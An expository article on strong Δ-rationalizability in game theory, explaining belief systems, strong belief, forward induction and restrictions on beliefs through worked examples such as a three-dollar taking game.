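# Strong Δ-rationalizability: how restrictions on beliefs shape the rationalizable strategies of extensive games

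## Background: strategies and beliefs in games played over time

Strong Δ-rationalizability is a solution concept in game theory, used to work out which strategies sensible players might follow in a game that unfolds over several moves. Each player does as well as she can given her beliefs, which must belong to a set Δ that the analyst fixes beforehand. This set captures what is plausible in the situation, for instance that workers with more schooling tend to be abler, or that any serious bid in an auction has some chance of winning. The analyst then repeatedly removes strategies that are not optimal under any allowed belief. The concept grew out of work on rationalizability in the 1980s, and the economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi gave it its present form around 2000. Most of the difficulty lies in the beliefs and in how they change when an opponent does something unexpected.

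### Games, information sets and strategies

An extensive game is a description of a strategic situation by its order of moves, by what each player knows at each move, and by the payoffs at each possible ending. A convenient example comes from *Sequential Games* (2026), the second part of a textbook by Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito. A referee puts a dollar on the table. Ann can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If she leaves it, the referee adds a second dollar and Bob can take both or leave both. If he leaves them, a third dollar arrives and Ann can take all three or leave them, in which case they go to Bob. Both players care only about their own money. (The textbook lets the number of dollars vary; three are enough here.)

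An information set is a point at which a player moves, given what that player has observed. In the dollar game, Ann has two information sets and Bob has one. Everybody sees every move there, so each information set is a single position. When two players move at the same time, game theorists usually draw one as moving first and join the second player's positions into one information set, because the second player cannot tell them apart. Information sets also represent private information. Battigalli (2026), in *Multistage Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, draws a separate tree for each possible profile of payoff functions and connects the trees by information sets.

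A strategy names one action for each of a player's information sets, so Ann has four strategies: Take-Take, Take-Leave, Leave-Take and Leave-Leave. Strategies include moves that will never happen because they may be needed to explain the moves that do, as in the textbook's entry game. A firm decides whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist earns 2. If it enters, the monopolist can fight, which leaves the firm with −1 and the monopolist with 0, or acquiesce, which gives each of them 1. Whether the firm should enter depends entirely on how the monopolist would reply, even though nobody observes that reply if the firm stays out.

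Take-Take and Take-Leave differ only in what Ann would do at a point that her first move rules out, so they lead to the same ending whatever Bob does. *Sequential Games* groups such strategies into one "reduced strategy". From here on, "Take" stands for both.

### Rationalizability when everyone moves once

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently developed rationalizability and published it in the same 1984 issue of *Econometrica*. The standard concept was Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, objected that players choose without knowing each other's choices. They can only optimize against what they expect, and rationality requires their expectations to be internally consistent but does not require them to be correct. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior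 and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and their information alone.

The answer is a procedure. Start with all actions, and call that set $R^0$. In round $k$, keep an action of player $i$ only if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponents that puts all its weight on actions still standing:

$$R_i^k=\{a_i : a_i \text{ is a best reply to some } \beta_i \text{ with } \beta_i(R_{-i}^{k-1})=1\}.$$

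Here $\beta_i$ is a probability distribution over the opponents' actions, and the subscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$". The rationalizable actions are those that survive every round.

In the following table Ann picks the row and Bob the column, and Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |

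Bottom is eliminated in the first round. A coin toss between Top and Middle gives Ann 1.5, 1.5 and 1 against the three columns, while Bottom gives her 1, 1 and 0. So whatever she believes about Bob's play, at least one of Top and Middle has a higher expected payoff than Bottom. Neither row alone is enough to eliminate Bottom, which does better than Top if Bob plays Centre and better than Middle if he plays Left. Right survives the first round because Bob would choose it if he expected Bottom. In the second round he can no longer expect Bottom, so Right is eliminated because it gives him 1 for sure, while the better of Left and Centre gives him at least 1.5 in expectation.

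The removal stops there. Top is best against Left, Left is best against Middle, Middle is best against Centre, and Centre is best against Top, so each of the four has a belief to support it. If Ann plays Top and Bob plays Left because he expected Middle, Bob gets nothing, though he did not reason badly. This pair is not a Nash equilibrium (in the only one here, both players choose by tossing a fair coin), which illustrates Pearce's remark that rationalizable profiles need not be Nash equilibria. Bernheim's example, a four-by-four game, has a similar cycle of best replies. Its only Nash equilibrium lies outside the cycle and gives each player 3, whereas players who stay inside the cycle and outguess each other equally often average 3.5.

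Removing actions that no belief justifies is equivalent to removing actions that another action, or a random mixture of actions, beats in every case. Schipper and Zhou (2024) point out in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* that this equivalence holds in each round of removal as well as in the limit.

### When a player sees a move she thought impossible

One can apply the same procedure to an extensive game by listing the strategies in a table, as if the players chose them all at once. In the entry game this removes no strategies. A monopolist who is certain that the rival will stay out expects to lose nothing by planning to fight. Yet if the rival did enter, fighting would earn the monopolist 0 and acquiescing 1. The procedure does not rule out fighting because it evaluates strategies only against beliefs held before play begins.

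A player has to choose well at each point she might reach, so she needs a belief at each point. Usually she can get it from Bayes' rule. Suppose Bob starts out giving 80 per cent to Take, 15 per cent to Leave-Take and 5 per cent to Leave-Leave. When Ann leaves the first dollar, Take is ruled out, and the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 75 and 25 per cent. If Bob now leaves the two dollars, he gets $3 with probability 0.25, or $0.75 on average, so he takes them. But if he had been certain of Take and Ann left the dollar anyway, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. He would know that she is following Leave-Take or Leave-Leave, but his earlier belief wouldn't determine how likely each one is.

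A belief system (also called a conditional probability system, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi) settles in advance what a player would believe in all these cases. It consists of one probability distribution $\mu_i(\cdot\mid h)$ over the opponents' strategies for each information set $h$. The start of the game counts as well, even for a player like Bob who can only wait there. Write $S_{-i}(h)$ for the opponents' strategies that allow $h$ to be reached. The first condition is that a player believes what she sees:

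$$\mu_i(S_{-i}(h)\mid h)=1.$$

The second is Bayes' rule, in a form that never divides by zero. If $h$ comes before $h'$, then for every set $E$ of strategies inside $S_{-i}(h')$,

$$\mu_i(E\mid h)=\mu_i(E\mid h')\times\mu_i(S_{-i}(h')\mid h).$$

If the last factor is positive, dividing by it gives the usual formula for conditional probability. If it is zero, because the player had ruled out reaching $h'$, both sides are zero for any value of $\mu_i(E\mid h')$. The player then forms a new belief at $h'$ and updates it by Bayes' rule until play reaches another history that the player had ruled out.

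A sequential best reply to a belief system is a strategy that maximizes expected payoff at every information set the strategy allows to be reached. In symbols, $s_i$ is a sequential best reply to $\mu_i$ if, for every such $h$ and every alternative $s_i'$ that also allows $h$,

$$\sum_{s_{-i}}U_i(s_i,s_{-i})\,\mu_i(s_{-i}\mid h)\;\ge\;\sum_{s_{-i}}U_i(s_i',s_{-i})\,\mu_i(s_{-i}\mid h),$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. Every belief system in a finite game has at least one sequential best reply.

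Fighting now fails the test, because no belief makes it worthwhile after entry. Leave-Leave also fails, since Ann would give up three dollars for nothing at her last move. Take and Leave-Take both pass. Ann should leave the first dollar if she thinks Bob will leave his two with probability above one third, and take it if she thinks the probability is lower. *Rationalizability in Multistage games* (Battigalli, 2026) gives the general test. A strategy is a sequential best reply to some belief system exactly when, at every point the strategy allows, no mixture of other strategies does strictly better against every strategy the opponents might still be following.

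### Initial certainty and strong belief

Suppose Bob is certain at the start that Ann is rational, meaning that she plays a sequential best reply to some belief system. He therefore gives probability zero to Leave-Leave. Suppose he is also certain that she will play Take. If she leaves the dollar instead, what should he believe?

If we assume only that Bob is certain at the start of the game that Ann is rational, then after her move he may believe anything that fits what he saw. He may conclude that she is playing Leave-Leave, in which case he does best to leave the two dollars and wait for three. But her move was not evidence of irrationality, because Leave-Take is a rational strategy that begins the same way, so Bob did not have to give up his belief that she is rational.

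Strong belief rules this out. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, say that a player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and stays certain of it for as long as the evidence does not contradict it. They compare it to a working hypothesis. For a set $E$ of opponents' strategies the condition is

$$\mu_i(E\mid h)=1\quad\text{for every } h \text{ with } E\cap S_{-i}(h)\neq\varnothing.$$

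Let $E$ be the set of Ann's two rational strategies, Take and Leave-Take. After she leaves the dollar, Leave-Take is the only strategy in $E$ that is still possible, so if Bob strongly believes in her rationality, he must be certain that she is playing it. He expects her to take the three dollars if given the chance, so he takes the two. Game theorists use the term forward induction for interpreting an unexpected move as purposeful and drawing conclusions from it about what comes next.

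Strong belief in a narrow claim does not guarantee strong belief in a broader one. Ordinary certainty does carry over, so if Bob is certain of Take, he is certain of "Take or Leave-Take". But suppose he starts out certain of Take and would switch to believing Leave-Leave after a surprise. He strongly believes Take, because he gives it up only once the surprise has refuted it. He does not strongly believe "Take or Leave-Take", because he gives it up even though the surprise is consistent with it. The elimination with restrictions therefore has to keep track of what players believe about every earlier round as well as the latest one.

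Whether people should reason like this is open to argument, because Ann might have slipped. *Sequential Games* treats that reading as a separate solution concept, in which a surprised player attributes the unexpected move to a mistake in carrying out a plan and expects no further mistakes. Bob would also take the two dollars in the dollar game on this reading, but in other games the two readings lead to different play. Battigalli and Siniscalchi do not present strong belief as the right account of forward induction, and they concede that the iterated version embodies "rather strong assumptions" about how players revise their beliefs.

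### Private information, and Harsanyi's way of handling it

So far each player has known the other's payoffs, but often she does not. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, and a bidder does not know what the object is worth to her rivals. A payoff type, written $\theta_i$, is a player's private information about payoffs, such as ability, cost or valuation. Payoffs depend on these types as well as on the moves. A player is now unsure of both her opponent's payoff type and his strategy, so her belief system covers pairs of the two. The earlier definitions still apply, with "strategy" replaced by "pair".

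What Bob does depends on what he believes about Ann's type, on what he believes she believes about his, and so on without end. In 1967–68 John Harsanyi found a compact way to describe this infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Each player has a list of Harsanyi types, each consisting of a payoff type and a label for the player's state of mind. A function assigns to each Harsanyi type a probability distribution over the opponents' Harsanyi types. If everybody knows these functions, one can derive the whole hierarchy from them. One then looks for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which every type does best given a correct conjecture about how each opposing type behaves.

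Battigalli (2003), in *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, criticizes how economists use this apparatus on several grounds, mainly that it introduces unstated assumptions. For convenience, applied work usually gives each payoff type exactly one state of mind. The beliefs of a player without private information then become common knowledge, even though nothing about technology or tastes implies this.

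The paper's example is a duopoly in which firm 1 does not know firm 2's cost. For illustration, suppose the price is 12 minus total output, firm 1's unit cost is 3, and firm 2's unit cost is anywhere between 0 and 6. If we remove, for each cost, the outputs that no surviving belief supports, firm 1 can produce anything from 2 to 4 and firm 2 anything from 1 to 5, depending on its cost. Firm 1 might produce 4 because it is sure that firm 2 has high costs, while firm 2 in fact has zero costs and produces 5 because it expects firm 1 to produce only 2. The textbook model rules out this combination because firm 2 knows what firm 1 believes about its cost, so it correctly foresees the output of 4 and produces 4 itself. Few readers of the model would notice that this exclusion comes from the choice of type space. The combination becomes possible again if the modeller allows several states of mind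 per payoff type.

Battigalli's other objections concern the idea of a starting lottery over types. In poker there is a moment before the deal, and it makes sense to give everyone the same prior probabilities. Two firms with private costs never had such a moment, so a common prior is much harder to defend. Learning does not solve the problem, because if the same two firms meet repeatedly with the same costs, they can learn at most to play a Nash equilibrium of the game they are actually in, not a Bayesian equilibrium over all the games they might have been in.

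Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, attribute the hidden assumptions to small type spaces, not to Harsanyi's formalism itself. A large enough type space includes every coherent hierarchy of beliefs, but its size makes it hard to use, and they know of no successful direct application of it. They propose instead to state the restrictions one wants to impose on beliefs and leave everything else open. For games in which everyone moves once, they prove that this yields exactly the outcomes that can arise in some Bayesian equilibrium consistent with the restrictions, so the analyst can find these outcomes without specifying a type space. Their approach has a further advantage in games played over time, because Harsanyi's offers little guidance on how players revise their beliefs after a surprise. Economists have responded to that gap with several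 competing definitions of "perfect Bayesian equilibrium".

### What people put into Δ

The restriction set Δ contains, for each player $i$, a set $\Delta_i$ of allowed belief systems, which may differ across the player's payoff types. The restrictions are usually understood to be transparent, meaning that they hold and that, at every point of the game, all players are certain that they hold, certain that the others are certain, and so on.

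Some restrictions concern only beliefs about chance and payoff types, not about how players who are free to choose will act. The players may know the odds of a chance move, share a prior over types, or agree only that no type of the opponent has probability zero. Work on reputation often assumes that every player assigns at least some minimum probability to a "crazy" opponent who is committed to a particular strategy.

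Other restrictions on beliefs concern behaviour. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, it may be common belief that any bid above the reserve price wins with positive probability. This mild belief implies that a rational bidder who values the object above the reserve price will never bid the reserve price or less, and will never bid her full valuation or more, since she could make a profit by bidding less. An analyst may also suppose that players expect stationary behaviour, or that they treat different opponents' choices as independent.

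In signaling games, the interesting restrictions concern what a player infers after seeing a move. For example, a restriction might require an employer to believe that a worker with more education is at least as likely to have high ability as a worker with less. It doesn't specify how strongly education indicates ability, and it applies even to education levels the employer did not expect.

The last kind bases beliefs on a record of past play. Battigalli and Siniscalchi imagine large populations whose members meet at random to play the same game many times, after which the frequencies of types and outcomes become public. New players then hold beliefs that match those frequencies, both at the start and after every move that earlier players made. If a new player sees a move that nobody made before, there are no frequencies to guide her, and she has to interpret it herself.

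## The elimination procedure and the reasoning behind it

Strong Δ-rationalizability adapts Bernheim and Pearce's round-by-round elimination of strategies to belief systems. Round 1 keeps every strategy that is a sequential best reply to some belief system in Δ. Each later round keeps the strategies that are sequential best replies to some belief system in Δ under which the player strongly believes, for each earlier round, that the opponents play strategies that survived it. Some recent work calls the same idea "directed rationalizability".

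### The procedure

With private information, what survives or drops out is a pair $(\theta_i,s_i)$ of payoff type and strategy, because a plan that makes sense for an able worker may make none for a less able one. Write $\Sigma_i$ for all of player $i$'s pairs, $\Sigma_{-i}(h)$ for the opponents' pairs under which play can reach the information set $h$, and $\Delta_{\theta_i}$ for the belief systems that payoff type $\theta_i$ may hold. Set $\Sigma_i^0=\Sigma_i$. For $k\ge 1$, the pair $(\theta_i,s_i)$ belongs to $\Sigma_i^k$ if there is a belief system $\mu_i\in\Delta_{\theta_i}$ such that

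- $s_i$ is a sequential best reply to $\mu_i$ for type $\theta_i$, and
- for every earlier round $m=1,\dots,k-1$ and every information set $h$,

$$\Sigma_{-i}^m\cap\Sigma_{-i}(h)\neq\varnothing\;\Rightarrow\;\mu_i(\Sigma_{-i}^m\mid h)=1.$$

The displayed condition is strong belief in the round-$m$ survivors. It imposes no restriction in round 1, because there are no earlier rounds. Importantly, from round 2 on, a single belief system must satisfy it for all earlier rounds at once. In a game without private information, every player has one payoff type, so the pairs are just strategies. Chance counts as an extra player whose moves are never eliminated, and players' beliefs about its odds go into Δ.

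Battigalli and Prestipino (2013) number the rounds this way in *Transparent Restrictions on Beliefs and Forward-Induction Reasoning in Games with Asymmetric Information*, and Battigalli (2003) does the same in his examples and main proof. Taken literally, the formula he gives as the definition repeats the first round as the second and so stays one round behind, but the final survivors are the same.

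The dollar game takes three rounds if beliefs are unrestricted. (Ann can take one dollar or leave it. Bob can then take two or leave them, and Ann can then take three or leave them to Bob.)

| Round | Ann's survivors | Bob's survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take, Leave-Take | take the two, leave the two |
| 2 | Take, Leave-Take | take the two |
| 3 | Take | take the two |

Round 1 removes only Leave-Leave. In round 2, Bob must strongly believe that Ann plays one of her two remaining strategies, so he takes the two dollars. In round 3, Ann expects this and takes the first dollar.

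The set of surviving pairs can only shrink from round to round, because the conditions on belief systems in round $k$ include all those in round $k-1$. Ann's set stays the same in round 2 and shrinks again in round 3, so the procedure can continue after a round that eliminates no pairs for one player. It ends once a round eliminates no pairs for any player, because the next round then adds no new condition. A finite game has finitely many pairs, so this happens after finitely many rounds.

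Ann also takes the first dollar in the backward-induction solution, which is found by solving the last decision first and working back to the start. Battigalli notes that strong rationalizability, the version without restrictions, leads to the backward-induction path in games where everybody sees every move and knows everybody's payoffs. The reasoning differs, because Bob's choice here depends on what he infers about Ann's plan from her first move, whereas how play reached a given point doesn't matter in backward induction.

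### What a surprised player believes

By the end, Bob is certain that Ann will take the first dollar. If she leaves it instead, none of her strategies that survived round 3 fits that move, but one that survived round 2 does, so Bob must then be certain that she is playing Leave-Take.

Battigalli calls the general rule the best-rationalization principle. Let $k(h)$ be the highest round so far whose survivors could have brought play to $h$. Because the sets are nested, all the strong-belief conditions together reduce to one for each information set:

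$$\mu_i(\Sigma_{-i}^{k(h)}\mid h)=1.$$

Each round corresponds to a degree of sophistication. A round-1 survivor is rational and holds beliefs in Δ. A round-2 survivor also strongly believes that the opponents are rational and hold beliefs in Δ, and so on. When a move surprises a player, he lowers the degree he attributes to his opponent to the highest one that fits the move, and keeps it there until another move forces him to lower it again. Bob therefore concludes that Ann is rational and thinks he is too, but that she isn't sure he will go on believing in her rationality once she has left a dollar on the table. This is a fairly generous reading of a strange move, since the procedure rules out the alternative explanation that Ann was careless.

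If a move fits no rational strategy, $k(h)=0$, and the strategies that survived elimination no longer constrain the beliefs of the player who observes it. Those beliefs must still lie in Δ, which is why restrictions on what players infer from unexpected moves can be so powerful.

When a player has several opponents, the condition above treats them as a block. If Carol does something plainly irrational while Dan's moves remain sensible, no surviving profile fits what has happened, and the player may stop believing in Dan's rationality too. This is hard to defend if the player regards the two as independent. Battigalli therefore gives another version for independent beliefs, in which the player applies the best-rationalization principle to each opponent separately and keeps believing in Dan's rationality whatever Carol does. The question does not arise in two-player games, which make up most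 of the cases that economists study.

### When nothing survives

In a finite game without restrictions on beliefs, some strategies always survive the elimination. With restrictions, none may survive, because a player's belief must both lie in Δ and be consistent with the strategies that have survived so far, and there may be no such belief.

Suppose Ann believes Bob is patient. Δ requires her to give at least a 50 per cent chance to his leaving the two dollars, and it does not restrict Bob's beliefs. In round 1, Ann expects at least $1.50 from Leave-Take, so Take is eliminated and Leave-Take is her only remaining strategy. In round 2, Bob is certain that Ann will play Leave-Take, so he takes the two dollars. In round 3, Ann has to be certain that he takes them, but Δ requires her to give this at most a 50 per cent chance. No belief system satisfies both requirements, so Ann has no strategies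 left.

Bob still has a surviving strategy. He must strongly believe Ann's round-3 survivors only at information sets that some round-3 survivor can reach. There are no such information sets, so this condition is vacuous. The conditions from rounds 1 and 2 remain, and taking the two dollars satisfies them in every later round. Looking only at Bob's set would therefore yield the prediction "Bob takes the two dollars", even though Ann cannot hold any belief that the theory permits. For this reason, a solution counts as nonempty only if at least one strategy survives for every player.

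The empty result means that Ann cannot hold this view of Bob while both players take her view as given and reason as the procedure assumes. One can conclude either that the restriction was a poor one or that players with such expectations do not reason this far about each other.

With private information, the procedure can fail in a milder way, by eliminating every strategy for some of a player's payoff types but not for others. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that every payoff type of the opponent has a surviving strategy if Δ requires player $i$ to give each of those types positive probability at the start and player $i$ has any surviving pair. Player $i$ must be certain at the start that the opponent's type and strategy form a surviving pair, and she cannot be if a type she considers possible has no surviving strategy. In a finite game, the solution is never empty when Δ restricts only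 initial beliefs about payoff types.

### The weak version

Weak Δ-rationalizability does not require players to keep looking for rational explanations of each other's moves. A pair survives round $k$ if it is a sequential best reply to some belief system in Δ that, at the start of the game, assigns probability 1 to the opponents' pairs that survived round $k-1$. After an unexpected move, a player may hold any belief in Δ that is consistent with that move.

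In the unrestricted dollar game, this removes only Leave-Leave, in the first round. Even if Bob is initially certain that Ann is rational, he may still leave the two dollars if she surprises him by leaving the first dollar. Ann can expect him to do so, which means Leave-Take also survives. The game can therefore end with Ann taking one dollar, Bob taking two, or Ann taking three, whereas under the strong version Ann takes one dollar at once.

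The difference is just as clear when a move carries information about payoffs. In *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2007) describe a game in which the first player knows which of three states, α, β or γ, is true. This player can end the game by going up, or go down and let an uninformed second player respond with $a$, $b$ or $c$. The second player wants to match the most likely state. For the first player, going down is worse than going up in state α, whatever the response, and better in states β and γ unless the response is $a$.

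The game has an equilibrium in which the first player always goes up, for fear that the second would respond to "down" with $a$. This equilibrium survives weak Δ-rationalizability as long as Δ allows the second player to believe that α is the most likely state after an unexpected "down". Strong Δ-rationalizability eliminates it because a rational first player never goes down in state α, so after "down" the second player must rule out α and will not choose $a$. The first player then goes down in states β and γ. Whether the second player responds with $b$ or $c$ depends on Δ. For instance, the response is $b$ if Δ makes β more likely than γ after "down".

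The weak version makes looser predictions, but tightening Δ can only shrink its set of survivors. In round 1, fewer beliefs are available to support a strategy. In each later round, fewer beliefs are again available, and they must assign probability 1 to a smaller set of opponents' strategies. The strong version lacks this property, because when fewer strategies survive, there can be fewer information sets at which a player still has to explain what she sees. Battigalli also shows that, under standard conditions, the weak survivors form the largest pair of sets in which every member is a best reply to some allowed belief that initially assigns probability 1 to the other set. An analyst who finds any pair of sets with this property therefore knows that all their members survive, without running the rounds.

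Strong belief implies certainty at the start of the game, so a strategy that survives the strong procedure normally survives the weak one too. This can fail when a player has no strategies left. In the example with the patient Bob, the weak procedure, like the strong one, leaves Ann without strategies in round 3. In round 4 the weak procedure requires Bob to be certain of an empty set, which is impossible, so it eliminates all his strategies too. Under the strong procedure, the round 4 condition is vacuous and Bob keeps one strategy.

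When all players move once, simultaneously, the start of the game is the only information set, and the two versions coincide as long as survivors remain. They coincide in Battigalli's example of two artists at a fair. Each artist privately knows her own ability, which is also the value of the work she will produce that afternoon. In the morning both decide at the same time whether to propose a swap, which takes place if both propose. Let proposing cost 0.1 and let abilities range from 0 to 1. An artist whose ability is above 0.9 never proposes, since a swap would leave her with at most 1 minus the cost. Once everyone knows this, nobody above 0.8 proposes, because the best work she could receive is now worth 0.9. With no restriction on beliefs, the threshold falls by 0.1 a round, and after eleven rounds nobody proposes, whatever her ability.

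Suppose now that proposing is free and ability is a whole number from 1 to 5. Without restrictions on beliefs, no pair drops out, because even an artist of ability 5 may propose if she is certain that anyone who proposes to her also has ability 5. But suppose Δ requires each artist to give positive probability to the event that the other has ability 1 and proposes. An artist of ability 5 then expects to lose from a swap and never proposes. Once these artists are ruled out as proposers, the same reasoning applies to artists of ability 4, and after four rounds only artists of ability 1 can still propose, with nothing to gain from swapping with one another. The restriction is hard to object to, since an artist of ability 1 can never lose by proposing. It is also easy to overlook in a description of the model, even though it determines whether there is trade.

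### A simpler version and where it goes wrong

Much of the applied literature uses a shorter definition, which Battigalli and Prestipino call the naïve version. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give it in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, and Schipper and Zhou use it in their work on level-k thinking. A pair survives round $k$ if it survived round $k-1$ and is a sequential best reply to some belief system in Δ that strongly believes the survivors of round $k-1$. That belief system need not strongly believe the survivors of any earlier round.

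The two definitions give the same survivors in rounds 1 and 2, where at most one earlier round restricts beliefs. From round 3 onwards the survivors can differ, because the naïve version lets a strategy survive round 2 under one belief system and round 3 under another, while the full version requires a single belief system that works for both rounds.

Often the analyst can build that single belief system by splicing two others together. Suppose $\mu'$ strongly believes the opponents' round-1 survivors, $\mu''$ strongly believes their round-2 survivors, and the same strategy is a best reply to both. Let $\mu^*$ be the system that agrees with $\mu''$ at every information set that some round-2 survivor can reach, and with $\mu'$ everywhere else. This system satisfies Bayes' rule because play can move from an information set where $\mu^*$ agrees with $\mu''$ to one where it agrees with $\mu'$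 only through a move that had probability zero under $\mu''$, and Bayes' rule does not constrain the new belief after such a move. The strategy is a best reply to $\mu^*$ because it is optimal at each information set under whichever of the two beliefs applies there, and $\mu^*$ strongly believes the survivors of both rounds.

The remaining question is whether $\mu^*$ belongs to Δ. Suppose one allowed belief system strongly believes a set of opponents' pairs, and another strongly believes a smaller set inside it. Δ is closed under compositions if it always also allows the spliced system, which follows the second system wherever the smaller set can reach and the first elsewhere. Battigalli and Prestipino prove that the naïve and the full version agree whenever Δ has this property. Δ has it if it consists of separate requirements, one for each information set, because the spliced system takes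 each of its beliefs from a system that already met the requirement there. This covers restrictions on initial beliefs about payoff types, among others. The property also holds trivially when there are no restrictions.

Problems can arise when Δ links beliefs at different points of the game. In a variant of the dollar game, the referee keeps the three dollars if Ann leaves them, so Bob always does best to take his two. Suppose Δ doesn't restrict Ann's beliefs and allows Bob two kinds of belief. He may think it at least 10 per cent likely that Ann will leave the first dollar, with his beliefs otherwise unrestricted. Or he may rule this out, but conclude if she does leave it that she has no interest in money and will leave the three dollars too.

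In round 1 Ann keeps Take and Leave-Take, and Bob keeps only taking the two. In round 2 Ann expects him to take them, so she keeps only Take. Bob must now strongly believe that Ann plays one of her round-1 survivors, which he can do if he assigns Leave-Take a probability of at least 10 per cent from the start.

The two versions give different results in round 3. The full version requires Bob to be certain of Take at the start and, if Ann leaves the first dollar, of Leave-Take, the rational strategy consistent with that move. Δ rules out this combination, so Bob has no strategies left and the solution is empty. The naïve version requires only that he be certain of Take at the start. If Ann then leaves the first dollar, he may conclude that she has no interest in money, which Δ permits. Taking the two dollars is a best reply to that belief system, so it survives, and the naïve version yields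 a solution in which Ann takes the first dollar.

The naïve answer requires Bob to believe in Ann's rationality at one step of the argument and abandon that belief at a later step, even though the answer looks more useful. Battigalli and Prestipino point out that people who apply the concept mostly cite the paper with the short definition. That definition does no harm in the paper's own examples and results, because the restrictions there are closed under compositions. Anyone who uses a new restriction has to check whether it is closed too. The easy argument for closure doesn't cover a condition such as "more education never lowers the employer's estimate of ability", because this condition compares beliefs at different information sets.

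### What the players must be assuming about each other

The procedure is defined using only beliefs about payoff types and strategies, but the reasoning behind it also involves beliefs about beliefs, such as Bob's belief that Ann believes he is rational. Epistemic game theory connects the procedure to this reasoning. A state of the world specifies each player's payoff type, strategy and full hierarchy of conditional beliefs, which covers what the player would believe at each information set about the others' types and strategies, about their beliefs, and so on. The analyst expresses assumptions about rationality and belief as sets of states and works out which strategies occur in them.

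For the strong version, Battigalli and Siniscalchi use these assumptions:

- (A0) every player is rational and has beliefs in Δ;
- (A1) every player strongly believes A0;
- (A2) every player strongly believes A0 and A1 together;

and so on without end. They prove that the pairs that can occur when A0 to A$n$ hold are exactly the survivors of round $n+1$, and that those that can occur when all the assumptions hold are the survivors of the whole procedure. The result requires a state space rich enough to contain every possible hierarchy. In a poorer space a player may fail to find a rational explanation for a move only because the modeller left it out.

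The word "together" in A2 is needed because strongly believing two claims separately is not equivalent to strongly believing their conjunction, as it would be with ordinary certainty. A move may be compatible with each claim but not with both, and the player then has to give up one of them. Under the assumptions, a player who cannot maintain both A0 and A1 keeps A0. This restates the best-rationalization principle as an assumption about the players' beliefs.

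The weak version assumes only that players are rational and have beliefs in Δ, and that at the start of the game everybody is certain of this, certain that everybody is certain of it, and so on. It makes no further assumptions about what they think later.

These theorems do not quite capture how economists usually think of Δ. If the restriction comes from the known composition of an urn or from a shared convention, players should never doubt it, but under A0 to A$n$ they may. Since A0 combines rationality with the restriction, a player who sees a move that contradicts A0 may conclude that the opponent is rational but has beliefs outside Δ. Battigalli and Siniscalchi noticed this and conjectured that behaviour would be the same if players never doubted the restriction.

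Battigalli and Prestipino state the conjecture correctly and prove it. They replace A0 with the assumption that players are rational and that Δ is transparent, so that common belief in Δ persists whatever moves are made. They then apply strong belief repeatedly, starting from this assumption. The strategies consistent with each step are exactly those that survive the corresponding round of the same elimination procedure.

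Strong belief in a narrower assumption does not in general imply strong belief in a broader one, but it does here because players observe moves and never observe beliefs. The moves that a rational player with beliefs in Δ might make are the same whether or not Δ is transparent, so the two assumptions are consistent with exactly the same information sets. At each of those information sets, being certain of the narrower assumption implies being certain of the broader one, and the same argument applies at every level. Someone who only wants predictions can therefore safely treat Δ as something the players never question.

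Priorities among beliefs can matter. Suppose everyone is certain at the start that Ann cares only about her own money, but Bob is willing to revise that belief. When she leaves the first dollar, he can conclude that she would rather he have the money. Leave-Leave is rational for someone with those preferences, so Bob can still believe that Ann is rational and yet leave the two dollars, as the weak version allows.

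Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove a general result of this kind for games in which each player's payoff depends only on her own payoff type. They assume that the range of conceivable payoffs is wide enough that each strategy is, for some payoff type, a best reply to any belief. If players are initially certain of the true payoffs but may change their minds about them, common strong belief in rationality yields exactly the weakly rationalizable strategies of the game with known payoffs. If players instead remain certain of the true payoffs at every information set, it yields exactly the strongly rationalizable strategies. Much of the power of forward induction therefore comes from assuming that a surprised player revises her beliefs about the opponent's plan but not about the opponent's payoffs. This is a strong assumption in laboratory experiments, where subjects may well care about fairness,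 and it should be stated explicitly in Δ.

### Dominance and computation

Applying the definition directly means searching through all belief systems, but when beliefs are unrestricted there is an equivalent test that does not mention them. As Battigalli and Siniscalchi explain, building on work by Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson, a pair $(\theta_i,s_i)$ drops out in a given round exactly when it is conditionally dominated. A pair is conditionally dominated if $s_i$ allows some information set $h$, which some of the opponents' surviving pairs can also reach, and a mixture of player $i$'s surviving strategies gives type $\theta_i$ strictly more than $s_i$ does against every surviving opponents' pair that can reach $h$. In round 2 of the dollar game, Leave-Take is Ann's only surviving strategy that reaches Bob's information set. Against it, Bob gets 2 by taking the two dollars and 0 by leaving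 them, so leaving drops out.

Battigalli shows that the weak version has its own dominance test in finite games where players move one at a time, see every move, know their own payoffs and are never indifferent between different moves. The test first removes all weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another strategy or mixture never does worse and sometimes does better. The test then removes only strictly dominated strategies, until none remain. In the dollar game, the first step removes Leave-Leave. Leaving the two dollars is then weakly dominated for Bob, since it costs him money against Leave-Take and makes no difference against Take, but it stays because it is not strictly dominated.

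Whether such a mixture exists is a linear programming problem, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A computer can therefore find the surviving strategies of a finite game by solving a sequence of such problems. Battigalli notes that the algorithm can also handle restrictions on conditional beliefs. With restrictions, however, testing for dominance alone is not enough. Take is Ann's best choice if Bob takes the two dollars, so no other strategy dominates it. But it was eliminated when she had to give at least 50 per cent to his leaving them. The computer has to search for a belief that satisfies this restriction, $p\ge 0.5$, and makes the strategy optimal.

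### How players revise their beliefs

The definition of a belief system used so far requires players to apply Bayes' rule whenever they can as they move forward through the game. It does not relate a player's beliefs at two information sets on different branches. *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) compares this rule with two stricter ones.

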